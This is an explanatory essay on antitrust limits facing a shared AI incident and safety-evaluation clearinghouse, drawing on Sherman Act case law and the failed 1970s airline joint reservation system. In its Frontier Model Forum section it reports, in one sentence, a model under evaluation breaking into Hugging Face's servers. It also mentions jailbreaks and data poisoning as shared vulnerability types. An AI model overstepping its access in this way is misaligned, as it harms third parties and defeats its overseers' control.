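# Antitrust limits on a shared industry clearinghouse for AI incidents and safety evaluations

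## What a shared AI safety clearinghouse would do, and the antitrust rules that apply

A clearinghouse is a central body that collects information from several firms, sorts it and passes it on. Competing AI developers could set one up to collect reports of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or behaved in a way its developer did not intend. It could also run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Because the members sell rival products, US antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, applies to whatever they agree to do through the clearinghouse. As a precedent, people often cite a joint reservation system that US airlines planned in the 1970s and that antitrust law is said to have stopped.

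Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, build similar systems and can expect similar failures. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that shared incident reports would let one company learn from another's mistake before repeating it, and that joint testing would catch dangers that a single company's tests miss. Competition also gives each developer a reason to test less than all of them would prefer, because one that slows down alone to test more carefully bears the whole cost and may lose customers to rivals. A few developers already share some findings, through an industry nonprofit and by testing each other's released models.

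The same closeness raises the antitrust concern. Companies that regularly discuss unreleased products can learn each other's plans and begin to coordinate decisions that buyers need them to make independently, such as when to release a model and what to charge for it.

### The model clearinghouse

The law is easier to follow with a definite arrangement in view. The one below is invented, and "model" in its name means a worked example, not an AI model. Five competing frontier developers fund a nonprofit, the model clearinghouse, with four functions:

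- It collects incident reports from the members and circulates them.
- It runs common safety evaluations on the members' AI models, including models that they have not yet released.
- It decides who may join and who may see the results.
- It can recommend that members delay or restrict an AI model.

Nothing in the description mentions prices, and the purpose is a public-spirited one. Neither fact takes the body outside antitrust law.

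### Section 1 and what counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." The U.S. Supreme Court has long read this to forbid only *unreasonable* restraints, and restated that reading in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). A literal reading would cover almost any business contract, since a contract always limits what somebody may do. Under the Court's reading, a plaintiff has to show both that independent parties made an agreement and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

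A firm that acts alone does not violate Section 1, even if its conduct hurts competition, though Section 2 of the Act, on monopolization, covers some of that conduct. An agreement need not be a signed contract. Felstead quotes a Justice Department manual that refers to an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors. Parallel behavior is weaker evidence of an agreement, because rivals in a small market watch one another and often do the same thing. Felstead reads *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), another Supreme Court decision, as refusing to treat that kind of tacit coordination as a violation of Section 1.

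The five developers might argue that they agreed on nothing and that the nonprofit made its own decisions. The National Football League tried a version of this defense. Its 32 teams are separately owned businesses. In 1963 they formed a company, National Football League Properties, to license their names and logos, and for decades it licensed many makers of caps and jerseys. In December 2000 the teams voted to let it grant exclusive licenses, and it gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive license for headwear. A hat maker called American Needle lost its license and sued. The teams replied that they and their licensing company were a single enterprise, and that a single enterprise cannot conspire with itself.

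The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010). Courts look at "substance, not form," and ask whether the arrangement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking" that would otherwise compete. The teams could have competed to license their trademarks to a hat maker, and they controlled the licensing company's decisions, so those decisions were agreements among the teams. The Court acknowledged that the question was closer for the licensing company than for the teams acting directly, because the company had its own management and the teams mostly shared its revenue equally. But it reasoned that any cartel could escape the law if setting up a joint company were enough.

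On that reasoning, the model clearinghouse is a vehicle for agreement among its five funders if they control its decisions. Nonprofit status would not help much, because the test is who controls the decisions and whose business interests those decisions serve. An independent board might change how the law treats the clearinghouse's own decisions, but members' promises to each other, such as to hand over incident reports or follow the board's advice, would still be agreements.

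Under *American Needle*, the need to cooperate also does not exempt an agreement from Section 1. The league argued that football requires cooperation because no team can play a game against itself. The Court accepted this but said it had no bearing on whether an agreement existed. Courts consider the need to cooperate later, when they decide whether the agreement is reasonable. Members of an AI safety body could therefore try to justify their agreement by arguing that they had to work together to find the danger, but the agreement would still be subject to Section 1.

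### How a court decides whether an agreement is unreasonable

Under the per se rule, some agreements are unlawful without any proof of their effects. In *American Express* the Court confined the rule to a small group of restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output," and noted that typically only agreements between competitors qualify. The standard examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers or territories, and limiting output. Good intentions are no defense. Felstead thinks a court could condemn the five developers per se for agreeing on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they did it so that each could afford more testing.

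Nearly everything else falls under the rule of reason, by which a court examines the particular market and asks what the restraint actually does to competition there. The burden of proof moves back and forth, in the version that *American Express* sets out:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a procompetitive rationale for the restraint.
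3. If they do, the plaintiff must show that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

A plaintiff can meet the initial burden directly, with evidence of reduced output, higher prices or lower quality, or indirectly, by proving that the defendants have market power and adding some evidence that the restraint harms competition. The rule of reason has three ordered steps, and many cases end at the first because the plaintiff fails to meet this burden. Those cases never reach anything like a weighing of benefits against harms, which is how people often describe the rule, as Felstead does.

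*American Express* was one of those. The company's contracts barred merchants from steering customers toward cards with lower merchant fees. The federal government and several states won a seven-week trial by showing that the contracts had raised merchants' fees. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that they had looked at only half of the market. A card network sells one product, a transaction, to a merchant and a cardholder together, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the price of the whole transaction was above the competitive level. The number of card transactions had grown by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013.

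That result offers the five developers only limited reassurance. American Express's contracts were with merchants, who are its customers, and lawyers call such agreements vertical. An agreement among the five would be horizontal, because they compete at the same level of the market. The Court itself drew this distinction when it discussed an earlier case, in which competing dentists had agreed not to give X-rays to insurance companies. It said it had been able to find harm there without defining the market precisely, because competitors had agreed not to compete in some way. A plaintiff suing over the model clearinghouse might therefore have an easier start than the government had in *American Express*.

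The second step poses a problem specific to safety projects, because the rationale has to be *procompetitive* and a lower chance of catastrophe is not obviously a benefit to competition. The members would most naturally argue that safety improves product quality. If lower quality counts as harm to competition, then a safer and more reliable product should count as a benefit, and so should research that no member could do alone. This argument seems reasonable for testing and incident reports, but it gets weaker the more an arrangement keeps products away from buyers.

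The clearinghouse's design matters at the third step. Suppose its incident reports include planned release dates, and a plaintiff has shown that the developers began to time their releases around one another. The members answer that the reports prevented repeated failures. The plaintiff can then reply that the same reports without the dates would have prevented just as many.

The quick look falls between the two standards. A court uses it when, in a phrase Felstead quotes from *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an arrangement would hurt customers and markets. The court then presumes the harm and goes more or less directly to the defendants' justification. Abbreviated review can also favor defendants. When discussing cooperation that a sports league plainly needs, the Supreme Court remarked in *American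 Needle* that courts can sometimes apply the rule of reason without detailed analysis.

Courts would probably judge most of what the model clearinghouse does under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to use the per se rule because some restraints between competitors are essential if the product is to exist at all, a point it repeated in *American Needle*. A similar argument applies to joint testing, since rivals could hardly submit unreleased AI models to a common evaluator without agreeing on some rules. The argument does not cover every agreement the members might make. For example, an agreement among competitors to sell less of a product is a familiar kind of restraint, even if the product is new.

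### Ancillary restraints

A joint project usually needs some rules that limit its participants. For example, competitors in a shared testing program might promise not to use certain information. That promise looks like a restraint on its own, but companies may be unwilling to submit models without it. Lawyers call such a limit an ancillary restraint, meaning that it is subordinate to a lawful joint project and reasonably necessary for the project to work. Courts judge it under the rule of reason along with the project. A "naked" restraint serves no joint project and only reduces competition. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), in a line that Felstead cites, that where cooperation adds to productivity "through integration of efforts, the Rule of Reason is the norm."

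For the model clearinghouse, a rule barring evaluators from passing one member's unreleased results to another member's sales staff would be ancillary in this sense. A rule requiring members to report incidents in a common format would probably be ancillary too. A clause fixing what members charge for access to their models would not be, because the testing works equally well without it.

Each restriction needs its own real connection to the reporting or the testing. In *American Needle*, the Court observed that two teams must cooperate to stage a game, but that it does not follow that 32 teams must sell their trademarks together. It added that members of any cartel could say their cooperation was necessary to produce the "cartel product." The five developers would make the same mistake if they defined their product as "coordinated AI safety" and then treated every act of coordination as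 necessary to it.

### Who can sue, and what triple damages mean

Four kinds of enforcer can bring an antitrust case, and Collins (2022), in teaching slides for Georgetown University Law Center, sorts them by what they can ask a court or tribunal for. Adding the details in the federal statutes and in the FTC's own guide to enforcement gives this picture:

| Enforcer | Criminal penalties | Orders to stop | Money |
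|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Yes | Yes | Triple damages if the federal government was itself injured |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No | Yes | Consumer redress in certain circumstances |
| State attorneys general | Only under state law | Yes | Damages for residents, or for the state as a purchaser |
| Private plaintiffs | No | Yes | Triple damages |

The maximum criminal penalties under the Sherman Act are a $100 million fine for a corporation and, for an individual, a $1 million fine, ten years in prison, or both. The Justice Department is the main US enforcer against cartels, and a safety body would risk criminal prosecution only if its members used it for something like price fixing. The FTC, by contrast, can bring a complaint before an administrative law judge and order a company to stop, and the company can appeal that order to the federal courts.

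Private suits are probably the more realistic danger. According to the FTC, businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust cases. There were 844 private cases in federal district courts in 2014, according to a US government paper for the OECD published by the FTC, and the yearly number had ranged from under 500 to over 1,300 in the preceding decade. Those figures are old, but they show that a clearinghouse could still be sued even if the two federal agencies were friendly to it, since a customer or a shut-out rival doesn't need their permission to sue.

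The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* entitles anyone injured in "business or property" by an antitrust violation to three times their damages, plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. If an unlawful agreement among the five developers cost a customer $10 million, the award would be $30 million before costs and fees. The customer would have four years to sue after the claim arises. The same title also lets the federal government recover triple damages for its own injuries, which could matter to companies that sell AI services to federal agencies.

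These sums help explain why developers might avoid cooperation that a court would approve. Felstead, who favors new legal protection for safety work, nonetheless thinks most of it, including joint testing and shared incident reports, would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. But a company learns this only after paying for the lawsuit. In a later article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) repeats the point about deterrence and says that whether an agreement is lawful depends on its precise terms.

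### The legal question behind each function

The four functions of the model clearinghouse carry quite different risks, and a court could approve one while condemning another.

Circulating incident reports could expose competitively sensitive information, which means facts that would help a rival predict or match a firm's conduct, such as prices, costs or release dates. A description of how a safeguard failed need not include any of these, but a report on an unreleased system might reveal that the system exists and roughly how far along it is. Unless the reports were a means of carrying out an agreement on prices or output, a court would normally apply the rule of reason and ask whether what the members learn makes them compete less hard.

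Common evaluations make that problem more serious because the evaluators handle the unreleased models themselves. Felstead notes that access to a non-public model may let a competitor infer facts about the market that nobody meant to disclose. Limits on who handles the models, and on what those people may pass on, are the obvious candidates for ancillary restraints. Evaluations also involve setting standards. If five leading companies settle on one test, they may simply measure safety better, or they may stop competing over how to achieve it and disadvantage companies whose products suit a different test.

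A sixth developer that the clearinghouse turned away could make a claim similar to that of American Needle, a supplier that lost its business after competitors voted together. Exclusion alone would not prove the claim. Much would depend on whether a company can compete without the reports and test results, and on whether the clearinghouse had a safety or confidentiality reason for keeping the developer out.

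The power to recommend a delay carries the greatest antitrust risk of the four. An agreement among competitors to hold back products restricts output, and courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se. Felstead counts a coordinated pause among the hard cases for that reason, but suggests that it may also be the most useful safety measure available. If the clearinghouse publishes a finding and each developer decides for itself how to respond, there may be no agreement to restrict anything. But if the five have promised in advance to follow its recommendations, or understand that all of them will, a plaintiff has the agreement that Section 1 requires.

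## What happened to the airlines' joint reservation system

In the early 1970s, a US travel agent had to telephone the airline to book a flight. A clerk there looked up the flight on a computer reservation system (CRS), a database of flights and bookings that only the airline's staff could use. Terminals in the agencies would have made the call unnecessary, and a single system for the whole industry would have let an agent see every airline's flights on one screen.

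According to two people who knew the industry, the carriers took up a proposal for a joint reservation system, studied it with a federal regulator's approval, and then failed to agree. Their accounts are more detailed than the story people usually repeat, which tends to circulate without a source. In that story, Robert Crandall of American Airlines proposed the system as a central clearinghouse for US travel, and the other carriers declined because it might violate antitrust law.

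### The first two attempts

Airlines had considered a joint system before Crandall became involved. In 1967, 21 airlines signed a memorandum of understanding to investigate a common system for travel agencies, the Donnelley Official Airlines Reservations System. William Duffy, an airline consultant, described the effort in a sworn statement for a Canadian competition case, included in the Competition Tribunal's *Affidavits of Expert Evidence of the Respondents* (1989). He says it was unsuccessful but doesn't explain why. Max Hopper, who led the later joint study for American, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Max D. Hopper* (2007) that the publishers of the Official Airline Guide, a directory of flight schedules, had planned to use microfiche and terminals like Teletype machines, which the airlines already considered old technology.

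In 1969, United Airlines, several other carriers and the American Society of Travel Agents (ASTA) tried again. They asked the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the federal agency that regulated airlines' routes, fares and agreements, to approve the Automated Travel Agency Reservations System (ATARS). Hopper recalled a second attempt, evidently this one, that would have used IBM's standard airline software. It "got political in Washington," he said, because the computer maker Univac and others complained that IBM was taking advantage. Communications lines were also still very expensive. The complaints about IBM are the closest thing to a competition objection in either man's account, and they came from IBM's rivals, not from airlines worried about their own liability.

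United's own computer troubles help explain why it supported a joint system in 1969. It had bought four Univac machines to run everything from spare parts to reservations. Hopper's team, then at the contractor Electronic Data Systems (EDS), told United that the machines could not handle reservations even if they did nothing else. In the meantime, United relied on an older system that counted seats but did not store passengers' names. EDS hoped to run a replacement for United and then bring in TWA and American, which had similar problems. The deal collapsed because EDS worked only for fixed prices and would not accept payment of its costs plus 15 percent. United bought Eastern Air Lines' software instead and began to build on it.

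### The 1974 application and the joint study

The third attempt began when an independent group, backed by ASTA, offered to automate the travel agencies. By then Hopper was running American's reservation system, Sabre. Agents handled about 40 percent of American's sales, by his estimate, and he did not want another company between them and the airline. When he ran into Crandall, the new head of marketing, he told him that someone else would automate the agencies if the airlines did not. Crandall called a few other carriers and persuaded ASTA to try once more with the airlines.

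According to Duffy, the carriers then applied to the CAB in 1974 for "authority for discussions" about a Joint Industry Computerized Reservations System (JICRS). Hopper described the purpose as getting the government's blessing "to sit down and talk to one another." The Board approved the application and oversaw the combined meetings.

Hopper ran the study from an office in Chicago for about six months, with money from the airlines and participation from ASTA. American contributed the most money and staff, followed by United. The study examined whether a common system was technically possible, whether its benefits would justify its cost, and whether the participants could find a workable way to govern it. Hopper thought the answer to each was a fairly clear yes. Duffy dates the end of the study to July 1975 and reports its conclusion that the system was technically feasible and economically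 viable.

Under the plan, the airlines would provide the initial money, the agencies would pay to use the system, and each side would receive about half of the benefits. Crandall felt he owed United an early look at the draft report because United had been the first to support the study. United thought the draft was far too positive, and Hopper toned it down before the other airlines saw it.

### How the project broke up

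Hopper then had to find airlines willing to pay, but few were after several bad years for the industry and with deregulation approaching. He also asked Ross Perot, the founder of EDS, to finance the system, but Perot declined.

United had a more specific reason to hold back. It had spent heavily on its own reservation system since 1969 and believed it was three years ahead of American. In Hopper's view, United realized that a common system would end that lead by giving its rivals the same capability.

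In the second half of 1975, American learned that United was testing its own terminals with corporate customers in Cleveland. Crandall told Hopper to prepare for United to leave the joint group. In September, Hopper asked American's board for $20 million, enough to buy four or five airplanes, so that American could offer Sabre to agencies if it had to. The group met in early January 1976, "agreed to disagree," in Hopper's words, and disbanded. Later that month, United announced that it would market its system, Apollo, to travel agents. American had its own announcement ready for the next day, and TWA followed with a system called PARS.

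Duffy describes the same sequence of events more briefly, writing that the carriers had "struggled to reach agreement on several critical issues" when United made its announcement. He does not name the issues in that passage, but Hopper's account suggests that the main ones were who would pay and whether United would give up its advantage. The travel press mostly blamed United, though Hopper remembered that Braniff and others were criticized too.

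### Testing the antitrust explanation

Neither man describes an airline refusing to take part because of antitrust law, nor do later accounts. The company Sabre, which began as American's reservation system, says in its published history that an industry solution lacked "the needed support." Travel Market Report's obituary of Hopper, *Father of Sabre Dies* (2010), reports that the participants abandoned the project when word of United's plan got out. These two accounts add little independent support, since both may rest on what Hopper and his colleagues had been saying for years.

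Both witnesses also had interests at stake. Duffy testified for airlines defending Gemini, a joint system that combined the reservation systems of Air Canada and Canadian Airlines International. He argued that rivals should be able to own such systems together, and he told the tribunal that the failed American one "would have been pro-competitive and efficient." Saying that US carriers had backed away for fear of antitrust law would have been awkward for his clients, so his silence on the point is only weak evidence that they hadn't.

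His firm had also taken sides in the U.S. dispute. Eleven airlines that competed with United and American had hired it to estimate how much those two earned from their reservation systems. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in *Airline Competition* (1986) that the firm's study probably overstated the profits. Still, the dates and the CAB's approval were on the public record, and an opponent could have checked them.

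Hopper spent much of his career at American and put most of the blame on United, which favored his old employer. He was also recalling events from more than thirty years before and was unsure of several dates. For example, he placed deregulation the year after his September 1975 request to the board, but Congress did not pass the Airline Deregulation Act until 1978. Still, he had little reason to hide it if the other carriers had refused on antitrust grounds, because that would have made American look bold and the others timid.

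The two accounts agree on the order of events even though the men had different things to gain. The usual story also has a practical problem, because the carriers had a regulator, the Board, that could protect them from antitrust claims, and they had already gone to it once. A carrier worried that the finished system might be unlawful would naturally have asked the Board to approve that too.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Some carriers may have mentioned antitrust risk in private, or used it as a polite excuse for not spending money. They may also have doubted how long the Board's protection would last. In October 1975, while Hopper was still looking for support, the Ford administration was preparing an airline bill meant in part to eliminate "anticompetitive agreements by the industry." That could reasonably have worried an airline considering a long investment in a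 joint system. This is conjecture, though. When Hopper brought up deregulation, he was explaining why airlines did not want to spend money on technology.

Antitrust law did affect how the project began, because the carriers thought they needed permission just to hold the talks. A few retellings could easily have turned that into the usual version, that antitrust law stopped them, although nobody has traced that version to its origin.

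### What the Board's approval covered

*Airline competitive conduct in a less regulated environment* (Eads, 1983) explains that the statute governing airlines until 1978 gave them no blanket immunity from antitrust law. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) granted immunity to individual agreements case by case.

The Board could approve an agreement if it found that the agreement was not adverse to the public interest. Any conduct that the Board had "authorized, approved, or required" was then exempt from the antitrust laws (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 1964). The plaintiff in that case, McManus, had failed in 1961 to persuade the same court that the Board had approved practices that were too restrictive. When he returned with an antitrust claim, the court held that the Board's approval barred it. This protection was strong because it stopped private plaintiffs as well as the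 government.

The antitrust protection, however, covered only what the Board had approved. In 1974 the carriers had asked for authority to hold discussions, and under the Second Circuit's reasoning that would have covered the meetings and the study. Building a common system, owning it together and setting its fees would have required a separate agreement, which the Board had not yet considered. The group broke up before it had one to submit. The Board therefore never ruled on the joint system itself, so JICRS is not an example of the authorities either accepting or rejecting a shared industry system.

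The Board would also have had to justify approving a final agreement. During the fuel emergency of October 1973, it quickly approved agreements in which airlines reduced the capacity they flew. It took the same approach in a July 1974 order, which a federal appeals court set aside. The court accepted that the original emergency had justified the haste, but held that the Board could give an anticompetitive agreement immunity only if facts showed a serious transportation need or important public benefits. The July order rested on little more than speculation that competition would waste fuel. A common reservation system would probably have been easier to defend, because it promised to save labor and did not require airlines to fly less.

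### What competition between separate systems produced

American had installed its first terminals in travel agencies by April 1976 and had them in about 130 offices by the end of the year, according to Sabre. *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, a business case study, reports that the first 200 installations brought American an extra $20.1 million a year in passenger revenue, a 500 percent return on the investment. Most of the value came from selling more of American's own seats.

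Travel agents were busy and tended to book from the first screen they saw, so the order of flights affected which ones they sold. Hopper said that United's display listed United's flights before its competitors' and favored United's connections. He had promised agents a fairer display that put the shortest trip first, whichever airline flew it. He then added what he called "a little tweaking mechanism," which could move an American flight up the list if it left within an hour or two of the time the customer wanted. Later, in regions where American had few flights, partner airlines paid to place Sabre in agencies, and in exchange American moved their flights up the display.

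Travel agents were becoming more important at the same time. GAO counted about 12,000 agency locations in the mid-1970s and 27,000 a decade later. By 1983, Apollo and Sabre accounted for 70 percent of the domestic airline revenue that agents booked. An analysis prepared for United that year concluded that putting Apollo in an agency, instead of a competing airline's system, would raise United's revenue by 13 percent. United disputed how others used that figure, but its own lower estimate put the profits from such extra sales at more than $40 million between 1978 and 1984.

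Other airlines complained about biased screens, high booking fees, and the owners' use of booking data against them. The CAB and the Justice Department investigated, and the Board issued rules that took effect in November 1984, weeks before the Board closed. Owners had to remove bias from their displays, share at a reasonable cost the data their systems generated, and charge every airline the same booking fees. United and American complied with the fee rule by setting uniform fees that were more than three times what some airlines had paid before.

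The complaints continued, and several carriers sued the two owners, United and American, in the cases that became *In re Air Passenger Computer Reservations Systems Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1988). The industry therefore had serious antitrust disputes over its reservation systems even though it never built a joint one. A joint system could also have caused harm, since its owners might have raised fees together or treated new airlines badly. But a display that all the carriers controlled would have given United and American less opportunity to favor their own flights.

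By 1985 the Justice Department was openly sympathetic to the idea of a neutral reservation system owned by a group of airlines. In a December report summarized by GAO, the department concluded that a completely new system was very unlikely to succeed, because computers and software cost too much and long contracts tied travel agencies to their existing suppliers. An agency that left United's or American's system early had to pay 80 percent of the fees remaining on its contract. The department thought a group of airlines might instead buy an existing system and make it neutral, which could strengthen competition.

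GAO was less hopeful. It objected that a jointly owned system would do too little for competition, not that it would be unlawful. Each agency generally booked through its own system, so an airline needed to appear in every system that a significant number of agents used. Adding a neutral system would not remove that need, so Apollo and Sabre could still charge high fees for access to the agencies they served.

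### Jointly owned systems and Orbitz

Airlines did come to own reservation systems together, though not in a single national project. In March 1989, Duffy expected four systems to serve nearly all US agencies:

| System | Airline owners |
|---|---|
| Sabre | American, with Delta proposing to join |
| Apollo | United, USAir, British Airways, KLM and Swissair |
| PARS | TWA and Northwest |
| System One | Continental and Eastern |

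Delta instead formed Worldspan with TWA and Northwest in 1990. European carriers decided in 1986 to replace their separate systems with two joint ones, Amadeus and Galileo. Cathay Pacific, Singapore Airlines and Thai Airways announced a third, Abacus, in December 1988.

These ventures show that competing airlines could share a reservation system without automatically breaking the law. They are weaker evidence about JICRS, because the American ventures competed with each other, while JICRS would have served the whole industry. Duffy listed older bodies that served the whole industry, including the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a shared fare database. But the Justice Department later accused airlines of using that database to fix fares.

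The Department of Transportation inherited the CAB's work on competition and adopted its own reservation-system rules in 1992. As it restated in the Federal Register (1996), it reasoned that every system in the country was owned by or affiliated with one or more airlines, and that each of those airlines had an incentive to use its system against other airlines. One rule required an airline with a significant stake in a system to take part in competing systems at the same level of service, if the terms were commercially reasonable. Otherwise an owner could have weakened a rival system by giving it poor information.

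The case for regulation weakened as the airlines sold their stakes. American's parent company made Sabre fully independent in March 2000. In 2002 the Department of Transportation proposed keeping some of the rules and dropping others. The Department of Justice urged it to cut back much further, partly because many of the rules had not worked. The Department of Transportation ended the rules in 2004.

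In 2000 the five largest US carriers, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest and United, were planning another way to sell tickets together, a jointly owned booking website called Orbitz. They could not ask the CAB for approval as they had in 1974, because it had closed more than fifteen years earlier. The Justice Department investigated, and a US Senate committee heard witnesses including the legal director of ASTA, the society that had once wanted a joint system.

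The economist Alfred Kahn, a former chairman of the CAB, also raised antitrust questions about Orbitz before the committee. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, circulated his testimony with its own comments. The institute thought the Department of Transportation could deal with the main problem by extending the reservation-system rules to the internet, but that some questions were for the Justice Department alone. The airlines went ahead with Orbitz, which is a clearer example than JICRS of antitrust concern about a joint airline system.

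### How far the comparison with AI goes

The airlines were proposing to share a sales channel. Schedules, fares and available seats are commercial information, and whoever controlled the screen that displayed them could take customers from competitors, so United could expect to earn more from Apollo than from a system it shared with everyone. An AI developer that learns why a safeguard failed has less to gain by keeping the explanation secret, because the explanation doesn't sell its product. But a developer that believed its testing methods were years ahead of its rivals' might, like United, expect to gain more by not sharing them, and a report about an unreleased model could have commercial value even if its purpose was safety.

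The CAB's approval also gave the airlines antitrust protection. The agency supervised the whole industry and could approve an agreement between competitors before they carried it out, which could prevent even private antitrust suits. The five members of the model clearinghouse have no such agency to apply to, so they would have to begin their talks under the ordinary rules of Section 1 or find narrower protection in another statute.

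## What AI developers share today, and what they say antitrust prevents

Frontier developers already exchange some safety information, without any approval like the one the airlines obtained from the CAB. The best-documented channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The developers say clearer antitrust law would let them share more. That may be true, but most of the evidence comes from people who want the law changed.

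### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta have since joined the Forum's four founders. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, lists these six companies as members. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any startup.

A board of representatives from the member companies oversees the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Under *American Needle*, a court could therefore treat the Forum's decisions as agreements among those companies.

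In March 2025 all of the members signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.
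- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum worked with members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define the scope and set up what it called "necessary legal protections."

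The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged improved safety protocols, security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They had also worked on guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

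The Forum also says that its system protects intellectual property while "ensuring antitrust compliance." Neither the announcement nor the update explains how, for example by stating whether a lawyer screens each report or whether employees who plan product releases may read it. The three categories don't include prices, costs or release dates. Information about capabilities of concern comes closest to being competitively sensitive, because it may describe unreleased models.

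None of the categories is specifically for AI incidents. In 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating one of its models, the model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could share the attack technique as a capability of concern, but the categories don't obviously cover an account of what went wrong inside OpenAI. Another developer would need that account to avoid the same failure. In its February update, the Forum treats incident reporting as a separate channel that is still emerging. The Forum therefore performs only part of the model clearinghouse's first function.

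### Sharing information about model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to address a more commercial problem, distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but the companies believed that Chinese competitors were distilling their models on a large scale and against their terms of service. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three were sharing information to detect these attempts.

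The companies were also unsure what they could lawfully share, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which summarized the Bloomberg report in comments to the federal antitrust agencies.

Meserole was more specific when he answered questions at the June hearing. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the full exchange. This is probably the strongest public evidence that antitrust law limits cooperation, because Meserole was under oath and identified a specific topic that members had not discussed.

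He also explained that companies would want to work together because the information needed to stop distillation is scattered across many of them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing signs of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, patterns in their behavior and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a fixed-length code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. A few thousand requests might look ordinary to one developer, but more suspicious once it learned that the same operator was also sending them to its competitors.

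Meserole did not say why countering distillation was riskier to discuss than identifying it, but the distinction makes sense under Section 1. A company can act alone on a warning, but a joint response might mean agreeing to cut off certain customers or limit access to new models, and such an agreement could fall under the per se rule.

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane (Just Security, August 2026), describes the difficulty. A developer could delay copying by releasing a new model only to trusted partners at first, but if a competitor sells a comparable model to everyone, the copier can use that one. The measure works only if the developers coordinate, which could make it look like an agreement to restrict output.

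### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI handled a more dangerous set of findings mainly through the government. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

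The companies described parallel discoveries and did not say whether either had shown its results to the other. They also did not mention antitrust law. Reporting to the government has an antitrust advantage, since a company's report to an agency is not an agreement with a competitor. The agency can compare the two sets of findings without either company learning the other's methods.

This approach suits a discovery that national security officials urgently want to hear about. It would be harder to use for a safeguard failure in an ordinary product, and other developers would learn only what the government or the two companies chose to tell them.

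Both companies also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If they made that decision jointly, a plaintiff could call it an agreement to limit what their products do. Such an agreement would be fairly easy to defend under the rule of reason, because the limit is narrow and few legitimate customers would miss the feature.

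### The evidence that antitrust fear prevents more sharing

Anthropic has asked for clearer antitrust rules, saying in a statement quoted by Felstead that clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards." The quoted sentence gives no example of an exchange that Anthropic's lawyers stopped. Schnabel and Crane write that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have likewise called for government action and suggested that antitrust concerns are a barrier.

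Schnabel and Crane give the fullest account of how antitrust law might deter sharing. A researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a competitor's model may want to contact a counterpart there directly. The company's lawyers can't easily approve this in advance, because the antitrust analysis depends on the facts of each case. A busy researcher who expects a slow review may never ask, so some sharing doesn't happen even though no lawyer has refused it. On this account, startups with few lawyers suffer most. They add that in off-the-record discussions, employees of some leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns.

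The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, had made a similar argument in 2024. It predicted, in a passage quoted by Schnabel and Crane, that without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" were unlikely to allow significant cooperation between rank-and-file employees. The Forum's agreement, signed the next year, suggests that this was partly too pessimistic, since lawyers did approve an exchange and the Forum has helped researchers at one company notify their counterparts at others. But the approved channel is narrow and took about a year to set up, which fits the Institute's view that in-house lawyers are cautious.

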